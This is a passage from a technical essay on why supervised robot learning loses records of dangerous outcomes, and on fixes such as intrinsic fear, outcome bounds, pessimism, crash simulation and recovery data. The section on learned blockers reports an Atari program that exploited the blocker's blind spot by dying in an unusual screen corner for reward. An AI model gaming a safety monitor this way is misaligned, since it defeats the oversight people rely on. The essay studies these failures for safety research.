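The coffee result is a difference of four trials, but luck in the test trials is unlikely to explain the bottle result. Q-OIL's advantage depends on imperfect supervision. When a simulated expert always corrected well, most methods learned quickly, and simple imitation was competitive.

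### How danger disappears from the buffer

A robot that has learned to avoid an accident stops producing records of it. At ten steps a second, a robot fills a buffer of 200,000 steps in about five and a half hours, and then each new step replaces the oldest one. If the robot drops its last mug after one hour, the buffer will contain no dropped mugs after about six and a half hours. Nothing in the training data then keeps the estimated value of a fast swing low, and the estimate can drift upward until the robot drops another mug. A supervisor who prevents accidents makes these records rare even sooner.

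Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard deep Q-learning program soon learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began always moving uphill and kept falling periodically. A larger penalty for falling does not help, because the penalty is deleted from the buffer along with the fall. Keeping every transition only slows the problem, since falls become an ever smaller share of the samples.

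Their remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the last few states before each catastrophe in a separate danger buffer and the other states in a safe buffer. A second network, $F$, trains on equal numbers from both and learns to recognise states that precede a catastrophe. The learner then subtracts a penalty from its usual target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear penalty. If the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, and $F$ is accurate, the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$.

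In the hill game, every program with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also helped with balancing a pole on a cart, provided that the danger buffer reached back far enough. When the buffer held only the last five steps, the warning sometimes came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended it to 20. Scores improved in all three Atari games, but in one the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same.

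They also tried simply sampling catastrophic states more often, which did no better than the standard program. This may be because the program learns little from the final step if the decisive mistake came earlier. For robots, this is a reason to keep data from the seconds before an accident as well as from the accident itself.

Sampling equally from the two buffers makes $F$ overestimate the probability of catastrophe when catastrophes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of all states precede a catastrophe, but states of a certain kind do so 5 percent of the time. Equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so $F$ will output about 84 percent for those states. This may be acceptable for a warning, but it is wrong as an estimate of risk. Weighting the samples by the true shares of the two buffers would correct it.

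HIL-SERL's demonstration buffer already works as a protected store for corrections, but not for failures. In the example above, as training grows from 10,000 to 40,000 online steps, the operator's corrections, including the mug rescue, still make up more than a fifth of each batch. But the share of any early mistake by the robot, such as the one that made the mug slip, falls to a quarter of what it was.

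A protected store of failures would fix that, but it can create the reverse of the usual bias. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 swings, half of which slipped, and the buffer keeps all 500 slips but only the latest 100 good swings. The estimated value of a swing is then 0.11, while its true value is 1/3. If the program has counted the 400 good swings it dropped, it can give each remaining one a weight of 5, which returns the estimate to 1/3. This is inverse probability weighting with a known recording probability, and it requires one counter for each kind of outcome.

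## When every dangerous state is missing

The corrections described so far need at least a few surviving records of each kind of outcome, but a careful supervisor leaves no records of dangerous outcomes. If an operator stops the arm every time the mug slips, no recording shows what would have happened next, so there are no records to reweight.

### Why weighting and replay cannot help

If a good supervisor always stops the robot before harm happens, the dataset has no record of what would have happened after a stop. Importance weighting cannot recover it, because weighting requires overlap, meaning that every situation the target policy would lead to had a nonzero chance of being recorded. Replay cannot recover it either, because it only repeats transitions already in the buffer. Any estimate of what would have happened therefore rests on an assumption from outside the data.

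Suppose two laboratories have the same arm and operator. In one, a slipping mug always settles back into the gripper and reaches the shelf, for a return of 1. In the other, it always falls on someone's foot, for a return of −10. The operator stops the arm in $s_3$ every time, so the two laboratories produce the same log, however many trials they run. An algorithm that uses only the log must therefore give the same estimate for the value of $s_1$ in both. The true value is 0.83 in the first laboratory and −4.67 in the second, so the estimate will be wrong by at least 2.75 in one of them.

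Knowing the operator's rule doesn't help either. When the operator stopped 90 percent of the slips, the rule was enough to find the right weights. Here the rule is even simpler, and the missingness is ignorable because the recorded state $s_3$ fully explains the stop. Ignorability means that recorded continuations from a state are a fair sample of the missing ones, but the dataset has none from $s_3$.

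### The range of possible values

An analyst can still work out which values are compatible with the log. Half of all swings reach $s_4$, for a reward of 2/3, and the other half stop in $s_3$ with an unseen return $x$ between −10 and 1:

$$V(s_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x, \qquad -4.67 \le V(s_1) \le 0.83$$

The careful path has a value of 1/2, which is inside this range, so the log is not enough to determine which action is better. The swing is better if $x$ is above 1/3 and worse if it is below. Such limits are called Manski bounds, and the earlier range of 60 to 75 successes in 100 attempts is another example.

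The range depends on how often the swing leads to a stop. Apart from sampling error, it is:

| Share of swings stopped in $s_3$ | Lowest value of $s_1$ | Highest value of $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 10% | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 50% | −4.67 | 0.83 |
| Unknown | just above −10 | just below 1 |

If fewer than one swing in 64 ends in a stop, the swing is better than the careful path whatever happens after a slip. But no number of stops can show that the swing is worse, because its highest possible value is always at least 2/3.

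The last row applies when somebody has deleted the stopped trials without counting them. The log then contains only swings that reached $s_4$, so we can't tell from it whether they were nearly all of the swings or a tiny fraction. Even a rough limit from another source helps a lot. If the operator is sure that at most one swing in ten needed a stop, the lowest possible value rises from about −10 to −0.40.

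Many designers avoid the range by choosing a number for the missing outcome that nobody has measured. Wang and colleagues give −10 and −100 as typical penalties and warn that the choice can change the estimated value considerably. The choice can also change what the robot does. If one swing in 100 ends in a stop, a penalty of −10 makes the swing worth 0.56 and the robot swings, but a penalty of −100 makes it worth −0.34 and the robot takes the careful path.

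A less arbitrary way to narrow the range is to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that the data cover and a part that they don't. They estimate the first by weighting and bound the second by assuming that average outcomes in two situations a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $L\,d$. Suppose swings at 0.5 metres per second have an average return of 0.6, and the operator stops anything faster. If $L$ is 2 per metre per second, the average return at 0.6 metres per second lies between 0.4 and 0.8. At 1 metre per second, it lies between −0.4 and 1, the maximum possible return.

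Khan and colleagues prove that no method can give tighter limits under the same assumption, even with unlimited data. The recorded data can sometimes rule out a value of $L$, but they can never confirm it where there are no records. In a test on a biological dataset with eight features, data generated without overlap were compatible with $L = 2$ in at least 99 percent of samples of up to 5,000 records, so an analyst with samples of that size would rarely have had reason to doubt the assumption. With 10,000 records, only 11 percent of samples were compatible with it.

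In robotics, the smoothness assumption is least believable where it matters most, because moving a mug a few millimetres can make it fall off the edge of a table. The assumption is about average outcomes, which change more gradually than single outcomes because no two trials are exactly alike. Even so, $L$ would have to be very large near the edge, and the limits would be correspondingly wide.

### The values that weighting fills in

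An algorithm that ignores the lack of overlap will still produce an estimate. Suppose the operator stopped 500 of 1,000 swings in $s_3$. Dividing the sum of the recorded returns by 1,000 gives 1/3, as if every slip had returned 0. Dividing by the 500 complete trials gives 2/3, as if the slips had the same average return as the other swings.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves the general result for single decisions. Ordinary importance sampling counts every action that the logging policy never takes as earning 0, so its bias depends on what those actions really earn. The choice between actions then depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose the designers subtract 1 from every return, which should not change the ranking. The careful path is now worth −1/2 and $s_4$ is worth −1/3. A slip still counts as 0, so the swing is estimated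 at −1/6 and the robot switches to it. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted their rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0, ordinary importance sampling did much worse.

They also prove that, even with unlimited data, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by the range of rewards times the largest probability that any candidate policy takes an unsupported action. If letting the arm continue in $s_3$ is the unsupported action, this shortfall is $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, the width of the range calculated above. They add that bad actions are the most likely to lack support, because whoever collects the data tries to avoid them.

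Sachdeva and colleagues used image classification and credit-card data to compare three ways of handling unsupported actions: refusing them all, filling in a reward for them, or considering only policies that take them with a probability of at most $\kappa$. Refusing them did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Filling in rewards from a regression model worked well until the team hid some input features from the model. Limiting the probability did well throughout. The limit reduces the effect of the unseen returns, though it doesn't reveal them. With $\kappa$ at 1 percent, returns between −10 and 1 can lower a policy's value by at most 0.1.

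The importance weights average 1 minus the probability of an unsupported action, so their average can be used to apply the limit. In the mug example, the 500 stopped swings have a weight of 0 and the others have a weight of 1. The average is 0.5, which matches the half of swings that lead somewhere unsupported. If somebody deletes the stopped trials, every remaining weight is 1 and the average no longer reveals the problem.

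*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead has the learner try the unsupported actions itself, as few times as possible. This is reasonable for a website that recommends films, but with the arm it would mean letting the mug fall.

### Accidents that get past the supervisor

Real supervisors get distracted or react too late, so the probability of recording a dangerous outcome is seldom exactly zero. The few accidents that result are valuable, and a team should keep the data from every one, but they support only weak conclusions about rare harm. If ten slips get past the operator and none injures anyone, the chance of injury per slip could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

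These accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. An operator probably watches more closely when somebody is standing next to the arm. Suppose somebody is there in half of all slips, and the operator catches all of those but misses a few of the others. A mug that falls with nobody nearby breaks, for a return of −1, while one that falls on a person gives a return of −10. Every accident in the log has a return of −1, so the swing seems to be worth −0.17. Its true value without the operator is −2.42. Weighting by the overall miss rate doesn't correct this, because slips next to a person still have no chance of being recorded.

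The opposite error is possible if the operator can catch slow slips but not fast ones. The log will then contain only the fast ones, and slips will look worse than they are on average. An analyst would need to know why the operator missed these slips before using them to estimate the ones the operator caught.

### Learned blockers

Another objection is that neural networks generalise, so they might learn to recognise danger from related examples, just as a person who has never seen a mug fall on a foot can predict that it would hurt.

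*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test. A person watched a program learn Atari video games and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe, replacing it with a safe one. The program received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second network, the blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. The blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set the blocker's threshold low because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

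| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

In Pong, the blocker also stopped every attempt by programs it had not trained with, including one that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

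The blocker's generalisation broke down in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points, so training rewarded deaths that the blocker missed. An early version of the blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training. The program then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike other positions, and let its pursuer kill it there. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

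Even where the blocker succeeded completely, it had learned only which actions a person would stop. A well-supervised log has plenty of these labels, provided that nobody deletes the stops. Training the blocker requires no record of a catastrophe, and the blocker doesn't estimate how bad one would have been. It can therefore replace the supervisor, but it cannot supply the missing part of the uninterrupted value.

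The blocker also has to stay on. After the program had mastered Pong, it still attempted the catastrophe in about one game in 100, because continued training sometimes made it forget the penalty. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both further learning and the randomness in its choices.

Labelling may also take far too long, especially when the robot rarely attempts a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time by multiplying the seconds per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the blocker. For Pong that was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or a little over four hours. A program that already avoided the catastrophe would attempt it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

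Later systems automate more of the help but still rely on people to handle danger. Lin and colleagues, for example, kept human takeover as a separate safety override that their automatic scheduler could not choose. When a person took over, the scheduler's current choice ended, so the scheduler could not learn what the person had prevented.

### Predicting failure from success

World models, which are networks that predict future camera images from the current one and a planned series of movements, are a more direct test of generalisation. If such a model could predict the fall that the operator prevented, it would supply the missing data.

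Recent results are discouraging for models trained mostly on successes. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, includes a case in which a real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model predicts a clean lift in images that look flawless and show the carton intact. *MiraBench* attributes such errors to an optimism bias from training data in which most attempts succeed.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often world models treat failed movements as successes. They slightly altered successful movements and ran them to see which ones failed. On 484 failed sequences in simulation, a model fine-tuned on its usual data scored 80 percent as successes, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. On a physical arm, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations made success-like predictions for 90 percent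 of the failures. Further training that included verified failures reduced these figures to an average of 38 percent in simulation and 33 percent on the arm.

A low rate of optimism is not enough to make a model useful. In another group of tasks, the models of Xu and colleagues scored only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but they also scored about 99 percent of successes as failures. A model like that would score both the careful path and the swing as failures.

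*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, including misaligned and badly timed ones, and compared each model with a baseline that assumes nothing will move. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4 percent lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. One model predicted the gripper's motion with 38 percent less error than the baseline but the object's motion with only 3 percent less, so it had learned how the arm moves but very little about what happens to an object after a bad grasp.

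A world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still produce realistic failures. *Prophet*, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), generated failures such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. Plausible failures like these can help train a policy. To estimate the value of $s_3$, though, they would also need to follow from the right actions, occur at the right rate and have the right consequences, and checking that requires real failures.

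### Pessimism

The most practical reply is that a robot doesn't need to know what lies beyond the stop if it never goes there. Pessimistic learning methods assign low values to actions and states that the data do not cover. In the form described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, the learner subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ that grows with its uncertainty:

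$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$, $\hat P$ and $\hat V$ are estimates of the reward, the transition probabilities and the value of the next state. In the mug example, the dataset contains no actions from $s_3$, so the learner gives $s_3$ the lowest possible value, −10. The swing is then worth −4.67, and the robot takes the careful path. The learner still can't predict what a slip would lead to, but its choice is defensible.

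This works only if the log still contains the steps into $s_3$. Suppose somebody deleted the 500 interrupted trials. The log then shows 500 swings, all of which reached $s_4$, so the swing looks well tested. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, the learner subtracts only 0.04 from 2/3 and chooses the swing. Pessimism protects against actions with too few records, but not against records that leave out the interrupted trials.

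Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how well pessimism can protect a learner when the truncated trials remain in the data. They built a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Trials that touched the lava ended early, while the others ran for their full length. They then replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three, but a policy trained to imitate the same data failed. The pessimistic learner assigned a low value to whatever followed the early ends, so it chose the behaviour that kept it within the recorded data for longest.

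The same happened on some larger tasks. A simulated one-legged robot often hopped well and stayed upright after training on wrong rewards, because the recordings in which it had fallen were short. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner acts as if it were also constrained to stay within the recorded data over the long run. If those data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can remain within them, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states.

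This result is encouraging for supervised robots, because the operator's stops keep the dangerous region out of the data and a pessimistic learner avoids regions where it has no data. Li and colleagues also tested this on a safety benchmark. They removed every transition that carried a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. These algorithms did about as well as the best specialised methods, which had used the full data, except on one group of tasks where the learned policies still incurred high costs.

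However, the proof assumes that the recorded next states follow the true probabilities for each action, so the filter must not select steps based on their random outcomes. It may remove the steps that start in $s_3$, but not the step that leads there.

The survival instinct also depends on the data. It helped little with a simulated running robot whose recordings all had the same length, since the robot could stay within the data without running well. Datasets with very varied behaviour also gave weaker results, because they contained many ways to survive, most of them useless.

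### Emergency-stop support sets

Emergency stops can also define the region in which a robot learns. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) end the trial with no further reward whenever the learner leaves a support set $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$, the states that a competent expert would normally visit. A person can trigger the stop, or a program can derive the set from recordings of the expert. This leaves the learner far fewer states to explore.

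The price is that the best behaviour may need a state outside the set. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at least once in a trial, and let $H$ be the number of steps. If every step earns between 0 and 1, the best policy under these stops falls short of the expert by at most

$$H \sum_{s \notin \hat{\mathcal{S}}} h(s).$$

For example, if trials last 100 steps and the probabilities for the excluded states add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the expert never visits an excluded state, there is no loss. The bound is usually higher than the actual loss, because it assumes that an expert who enters an excluded state would otherwise have earned the maximum.

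In a grid world with slippery ice, Ainsworth and colleagues excluded the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit. Learning became much faster, and the final performance was only slightly lower. Ten recordings of the expert were enough to find a good set of states to exclude. In a simulated running task, ordinary training often ended with the robot on its back, scooting along the ground. Stopping a trial when any measurement passed a simple limit kept the robot out of those positions, and it learned to run faster.

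The bound holds even when nothing is known about the excluded states, because it assumes that rewards are never negative. Ending a trial with no further reward is then the worst possible outcome, so switching off the stops later cannot lower a policy's return. This argument fails if a slip can lead to a return of −10. Suppose one swing in ten ends in a slip. If every stop counts as 0, the swing is worth 0.60 and the robot prefers it to the careful path. Without the stops, the swing would be worth −0.40. The designers could assign −10 to each stop instead, but they would have to know that no outcome is worse than that.

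### Where pessimism fails

A pessimistic robot avoids actions that lead to $s_3$, but it can still end up there if somebody bumps into the arm or hands it a wet mug. Once the mug is slipping, the robot assigns every action the same low value because it has no data on any of them. Lowering the mug onto the table might be the best response and continuing to swing the worst, but the robot has no basis for choosing between them. Even if the chance of such a disturbance is only 1 in 1,000 at each step, 63 percent of 1,000-step runs will include at least one.

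Pessimism also rules out unrecorded states that are safe. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of the theory, explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. It has no such guarantee for other policies. If a slipping mug would have settled back into the gripper every time, the swing is worth 0.83, and a robot that avoids it loses a third of a point on every trial. Novice operators tend to step in early, which increases this loss because the robot will avoid many situations from which it could have recovered.

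The operator's interventions may also be why the recorded behaviour was safe. Suppose the careful path goes wrong in 2 percent of trials, and the operator stops the arm each time. Even the most cautious policy in the data then sometimes reaches the edge of the states the data cover. No policy is certain to stay within those states, so the condition behind the safety guarantee of Li and colleagues fails. Over 50 trials without the operator, the careful path has a 64 percent chance of going wrong at least once. Pessimism can still choose the path with the fewest stops, but it cannot make that path safe to run without an operator.

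Avoiding danger is also a different task from estimating risk. Suppose the log records one stop in every 1,000 careful trials. If each stop prevented a chipped mug, with a loss of 1, the expected loss from running without the operator is 0.001 per trial. If each stop prevented an injury, with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 1 per trial, twice the careful path's reward. A pessimistic learner that uses −10 for everything unseen will estimate the loss at about 0.01 per trial in both cases. That may be enough to choose between two paths, but a factory deciding whether the arm can run without an operator needs to know how bad the accident would be.

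## Ways to supply the missing dangerous outcomes

Engineers can estimate how bad a prevented accident would have been by simulating what would have happened if the trial had continued, using accidents that other people recorded, staging failures on purpose, or letting some harmless failures happen. Each method relies on a different assumption. Some of these assumptions are easy to test, but testing others would require letting the accident happen.

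### Simulating what would have followed a takeover

When a company tests self-driving cars, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over if a collision threatens. The collision record therefore reflects both the car's driving and the operator's interventions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates what Waymo's cars would have done without the operator. The data cover more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them driven with an operator on board.

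For each takeover, they start a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator stepped in. They feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software and let it drive on for a few seconds. At first, all other road users move as they did in the recording. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, they count the takeover as harmless.

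An overlap doesn't prove that a collision would have happened, because the other drivers in the recording were reacting to the operator. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in the simulation that car hits the slowing Waymo, though a real driver would probably have braked. So after an overlap, Schwall and colleagues replace the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

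More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The others added 27 contacts to the 20 that really happened. In two of those 20, the simulation showed that the contact would have been worse without the operator, so the final count lists them as simulated:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
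| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Angled collisions appear almost only in the simulations, yet they account for about a quarter of fatal collisions on comparable American roads, against 5 percent for rear-end ones. In the most severe event in the dataset, also simulated, another car turns left across the Waymo's path. An analyst with only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the actual and simulated contacts combined, and would have misjudged which kind of collision to worry about.

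These counts depend on the models of other people. Waymo's models were deterministic, so each situation had only one outcome. Suppose that in 100 takeovers a driver with typical reactions would have stopped just in time, but one driver in ten would have been too slow. With a deterministic model of typical reactions, the count would be zero, although about ten contacts would have happened. Waymo also applied the models only after an overlap, so they could remove a contact from the count but never add one. In the head-on case, Schwall and colleagues assumed that the driver of a car going the wrong way at night was impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved, which gave an impact at 29 miles per hour. They call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

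A simulation may produce no dangerous outcomes if its driver model is too cautious. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes simulations in which a leading car brakes and a simulated driver follows. A pilot run with the default settings of a standard driver model produced no contacts because that model keeps very large gaps. The researchers then used a range of drivers from timid to aggressive. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that standard traffic models in general have this weakness because their designers built them for crash-free driving. In its simulation, each vehicle has a chance of temporarily overlooking other vehicles or traffic lights. The simulation also multiplies the base probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, so that collisions happen often enough to study. Because the factor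 is known, importance weights can correct for it afterwards.

Newer work also compares simulated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, cars tend to brake increasingly hard as the impact approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a simulator that reproduces this pattern, whereas vehicles in two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating. This comparison is a useful check on how crashes unfold, but it can't show how often they would happen.

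For a robot arm, the equivalent simulation would have to predict whether a slipping mug falls. This is probably harder than predicting a car's path over a few seconds, because it depends on friction, which the log doesn't contain.

### Borrowing accidents that nobody prevented

Dashcams have recorded thousands of crashes that no safety operator was there to prevent. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses such recordings to correct world models, which predict future camera images. When two existing world models were given the view from a car shortly before a real crash, they often generated a future without the crash. The researchers then trained their own model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. This model predicted imminent collisions more faithfully, and its rate of false collisions in routine driving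 was relatively low.

This method assumes that the accidents in the videos resemble the ones that safety operators prevent. These crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways. The model also can't learn from the training data how common collisions are, because about 40 percent of the clips contain one.

To test the model on a real vehicle without endangering anyone, the researchers moved a dummy pedestrian on a wheeled cart across the path of a slow-moving van with a human driver. They note that many dangerous events "cannot be deliberately collected at scale without unacceptable risk".

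Much less of this material exists for robot arms. The failed trials that Selvaraj and colleagues released come closest, but those failures were presumably mild, since an operator let them run.

### Staging failures and recording the way out

Laboratories can produce mild failures themselves and record how to recover from them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave operators two rules for takeovers. First, the operator returns the robot to a familiar earlier state before completing the current step of the task. If a mug is slipping, for example, the operator could set it down, let go and grasp it again. Second, the operator ends the trial after completing that step, even if later steps remain.

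Hu and colleagues defend the second rule, which ends the trial after the intervention, by arguing that later steps would start from situations that the robot and the operator had produced together, and that the robot might never reach alone. They tested the rule on only one task, a simulated assembly task, using imitation learning. Policies improved faster when trials ended after the intervention than when the robot carried on. A learner that estimates values would lose the evidence of whether the robot could have finished the task after the intervention. It would also need the log to mark these endings as cuts, because the task was not over.

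With RaC and five hours of data, a real two-armed robot hung up a shirt in 78.3 percent of trials, while an earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75 percent on a similar task. Much of the benefit seems to come from repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and the robot can always recover, it will succeed within three attempts 94 percent of the time. But a robot can't recover from a shattered mug. Recovery data provide actions to take while the mug is slipping, which a pessimistic learner lacked, but they contain no information about how bad a fall would have been.

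Recoveries are slow to collect on a robot because someone has to set up each failure, steer the robot out of it and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people set up the failures and fix them with their own hands while a first-person camera recorded. An operator collected 516.5 usable recoveries per hour this way, compared with 49.0 on the robot.

Hands and grippers move differently, so the method takes only coarse information from the human recordings, namely how large the remaining correction is and how it unfolds over the next moments. The robot data supply the direction and the contact. A separate network estimates whether the robot needs to recover at all, and the human information affects the robot's actions only if it does. On four tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each from failed starting states, the average results were:

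| Training data | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 52.5% |
| The same plus 300 human recoveries, simply mixed in | 71.2% |
| The same plus 300 human recoveries, with EgoRecovery | 85.0% |

Human recoveries help a great deal, but only alongside some robot recoveries. Ge and colleagues compared mixes that took equal effort to collect, counting ten human recoveries as one robot recovery. A mix of 50 robot and 300 human recoveries gave 85 percent, 20 robot and 600 human recoveries gave 75 percent, and 80 robot recoveries alone gave 60 percent.

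Hu and colleagues warn that failures staged by a person may not match the errors a learned policy makes, so they collected failures during the robot's own runs. Ge and colleagues started their tests from staged failures of the same types as those in the training data, so the 85 percent may not carry over to mistakes the robot makes on its own. Staged data also doesn't show how often each failure would normally occur, because the proportions in the dataset reflect what people chose to set up.

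### Keeping the mistake next to its correction

*WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on a world model from the X Square Robot team, describes two kinds of intervention. In an immediate intervention, the operator takes over as soon as something goes wrong and continues from there. In a rollback-and-replay intervention, the team keeps the recording of the robot's mistake, returns the robot and the scene to roughly their state before it, and has the operator make a corrected movement. The dataset then contains two movements from nearly the same situation, with the outcome of each.

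The team wanted this contrast to counter the optimistic bias that world models learn from successful trials. A model that has rarely seen a gripper close on nothing can generate "magnet-like" grasps, in which the object jumps across a visible gap into the gripper. A recorded miss from the same starting point gives the model evidence that the outcome depends on the exact movement.

A physical scene never returns exactly to its earlier state. The mug may be a few millimetres to the left, or its handle may have dried. The team therefore treats the two recordings as locally matched examples, and checks the robot's state and the images around the rollback point before comparing the recordings directly. When cleaning the data, the team keeps missed grasps, drops and collisions but rejects corrupted video. It counts a takeover as a successful recovery only if there is separate evidence of one.

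The team ran the same robot policies in the finished world model and on a real robot. The results were similar, and the policy versions ranked in the same order. This supports the model as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the rollback data. The method is also limited because someone has to let the mistake happen before rolling it back.

### Inferring a correction from successful trials

A failed trial shows what went wrong but not what would have worked. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a computational method to infer what would have worked. For each moment of a failed trial, the method looks for a similar moment in a successful one and uses it to guide the policy toward new candidate actions. One network predicts the result of each candidate, and another scores that prediction. The highest-scoring candidate replaces the original action in the training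 data. Both networks learned first from videos of people and then from robot trials, including failures.

Across seven real tasks, the average success rate rose from 40 to 81 percent, although people only reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes. Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections by restoring 30 failed states and running candidate corrections from them. The top-ranked candidate rescued the trial in 63.3 percent of cases, the middle-ranked one in 33.3 percent and the lowest-ranked one in 3.3 percent.

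The method assumes that a failed situation is close enough to a successful one for the same kind of movement to help. Two thresholds on similarity and a further check on the predicted improvement are supposed to enforce this. To see how well they work, the team sorted 37 failed trials by how far things had gone wrong:

| State when the error began | Trials | Trials that supplied corrections | Frames used for training |
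|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviation, task still possible | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Larger deviation, task still possible | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Task no longer possible | 8 | 3 | 18% |

The boundary between small and larger deviations was about 3 centimetres on average, so the method supplies most of its corrections for near misses. The 18 percent in the last row are errors, because no action could have completed the task in those trials. These errors made up just under 7 percent of all corrections, so they probably did little harm to the policy. But someone who used the same networks to judge risk would sometimes classify a hopeless situation as recoverable, and hopeless situations include the worst accidents.

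Poor corrections can also be worse than none. On five of the tasks, the success rate was 62.7 percent after training without corrections and 52 percent after training with corrections picked at random from the same candidates.

### Generating failures on video

Researchers can also use recorded failures to generate new ones. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's motion from a failed trial and transfers it to the scene of a successful one. A world model, fine-tuned on both kinds of trial, then generates a video of what would happen. In one example, a robot drops a reel of electronic parts outside a bin, and the generated video shows a blue reel from another trial landing on the table after a similar drop.

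The transferred motion doesn't always cause a failure in the new scene, so the team labels each video by what it shows. Of 108 candidates for one experiment, 75 became failure clips, including six that showed a different failure than intended. Across all the generated videos, reviewers and automatic checks removed 9.8 percent of the industrial data and 11.2 percent of the data for a second set of tasks.

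These removal rates don't measure physical accuracy. Reviewers can reject a video in which the reel melts into the table, but they can't easily tell whether a plausible drop would really have happened. As the milk carton example in *MiraBench* shows, a video can look flawless and still show the wrong outcome.

The generated clips did help a program that detects failures in camera images. After training on 66 real trials, the detector found 28 of 36 failures in a separate recording session and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean trials. With the 75 generated clips added, it found 33 failures and raised no false alarms. On the second set of tasks, accuracy rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. The two versions of the industrial detector also differed in how long they were trained and which ordinary moments were in their training data, so the clips may not explain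 the whole gain.

Santhosh and colleagues tested only failure detection. Clips that help a detector can still distort value estimates, because only value estimation requires drops to occur at the right rate. The method also requires a recorded failure, so if an operator has prevented every fall onto a person's foot, there is no such motion to transfer.

### Simulating the stop itself

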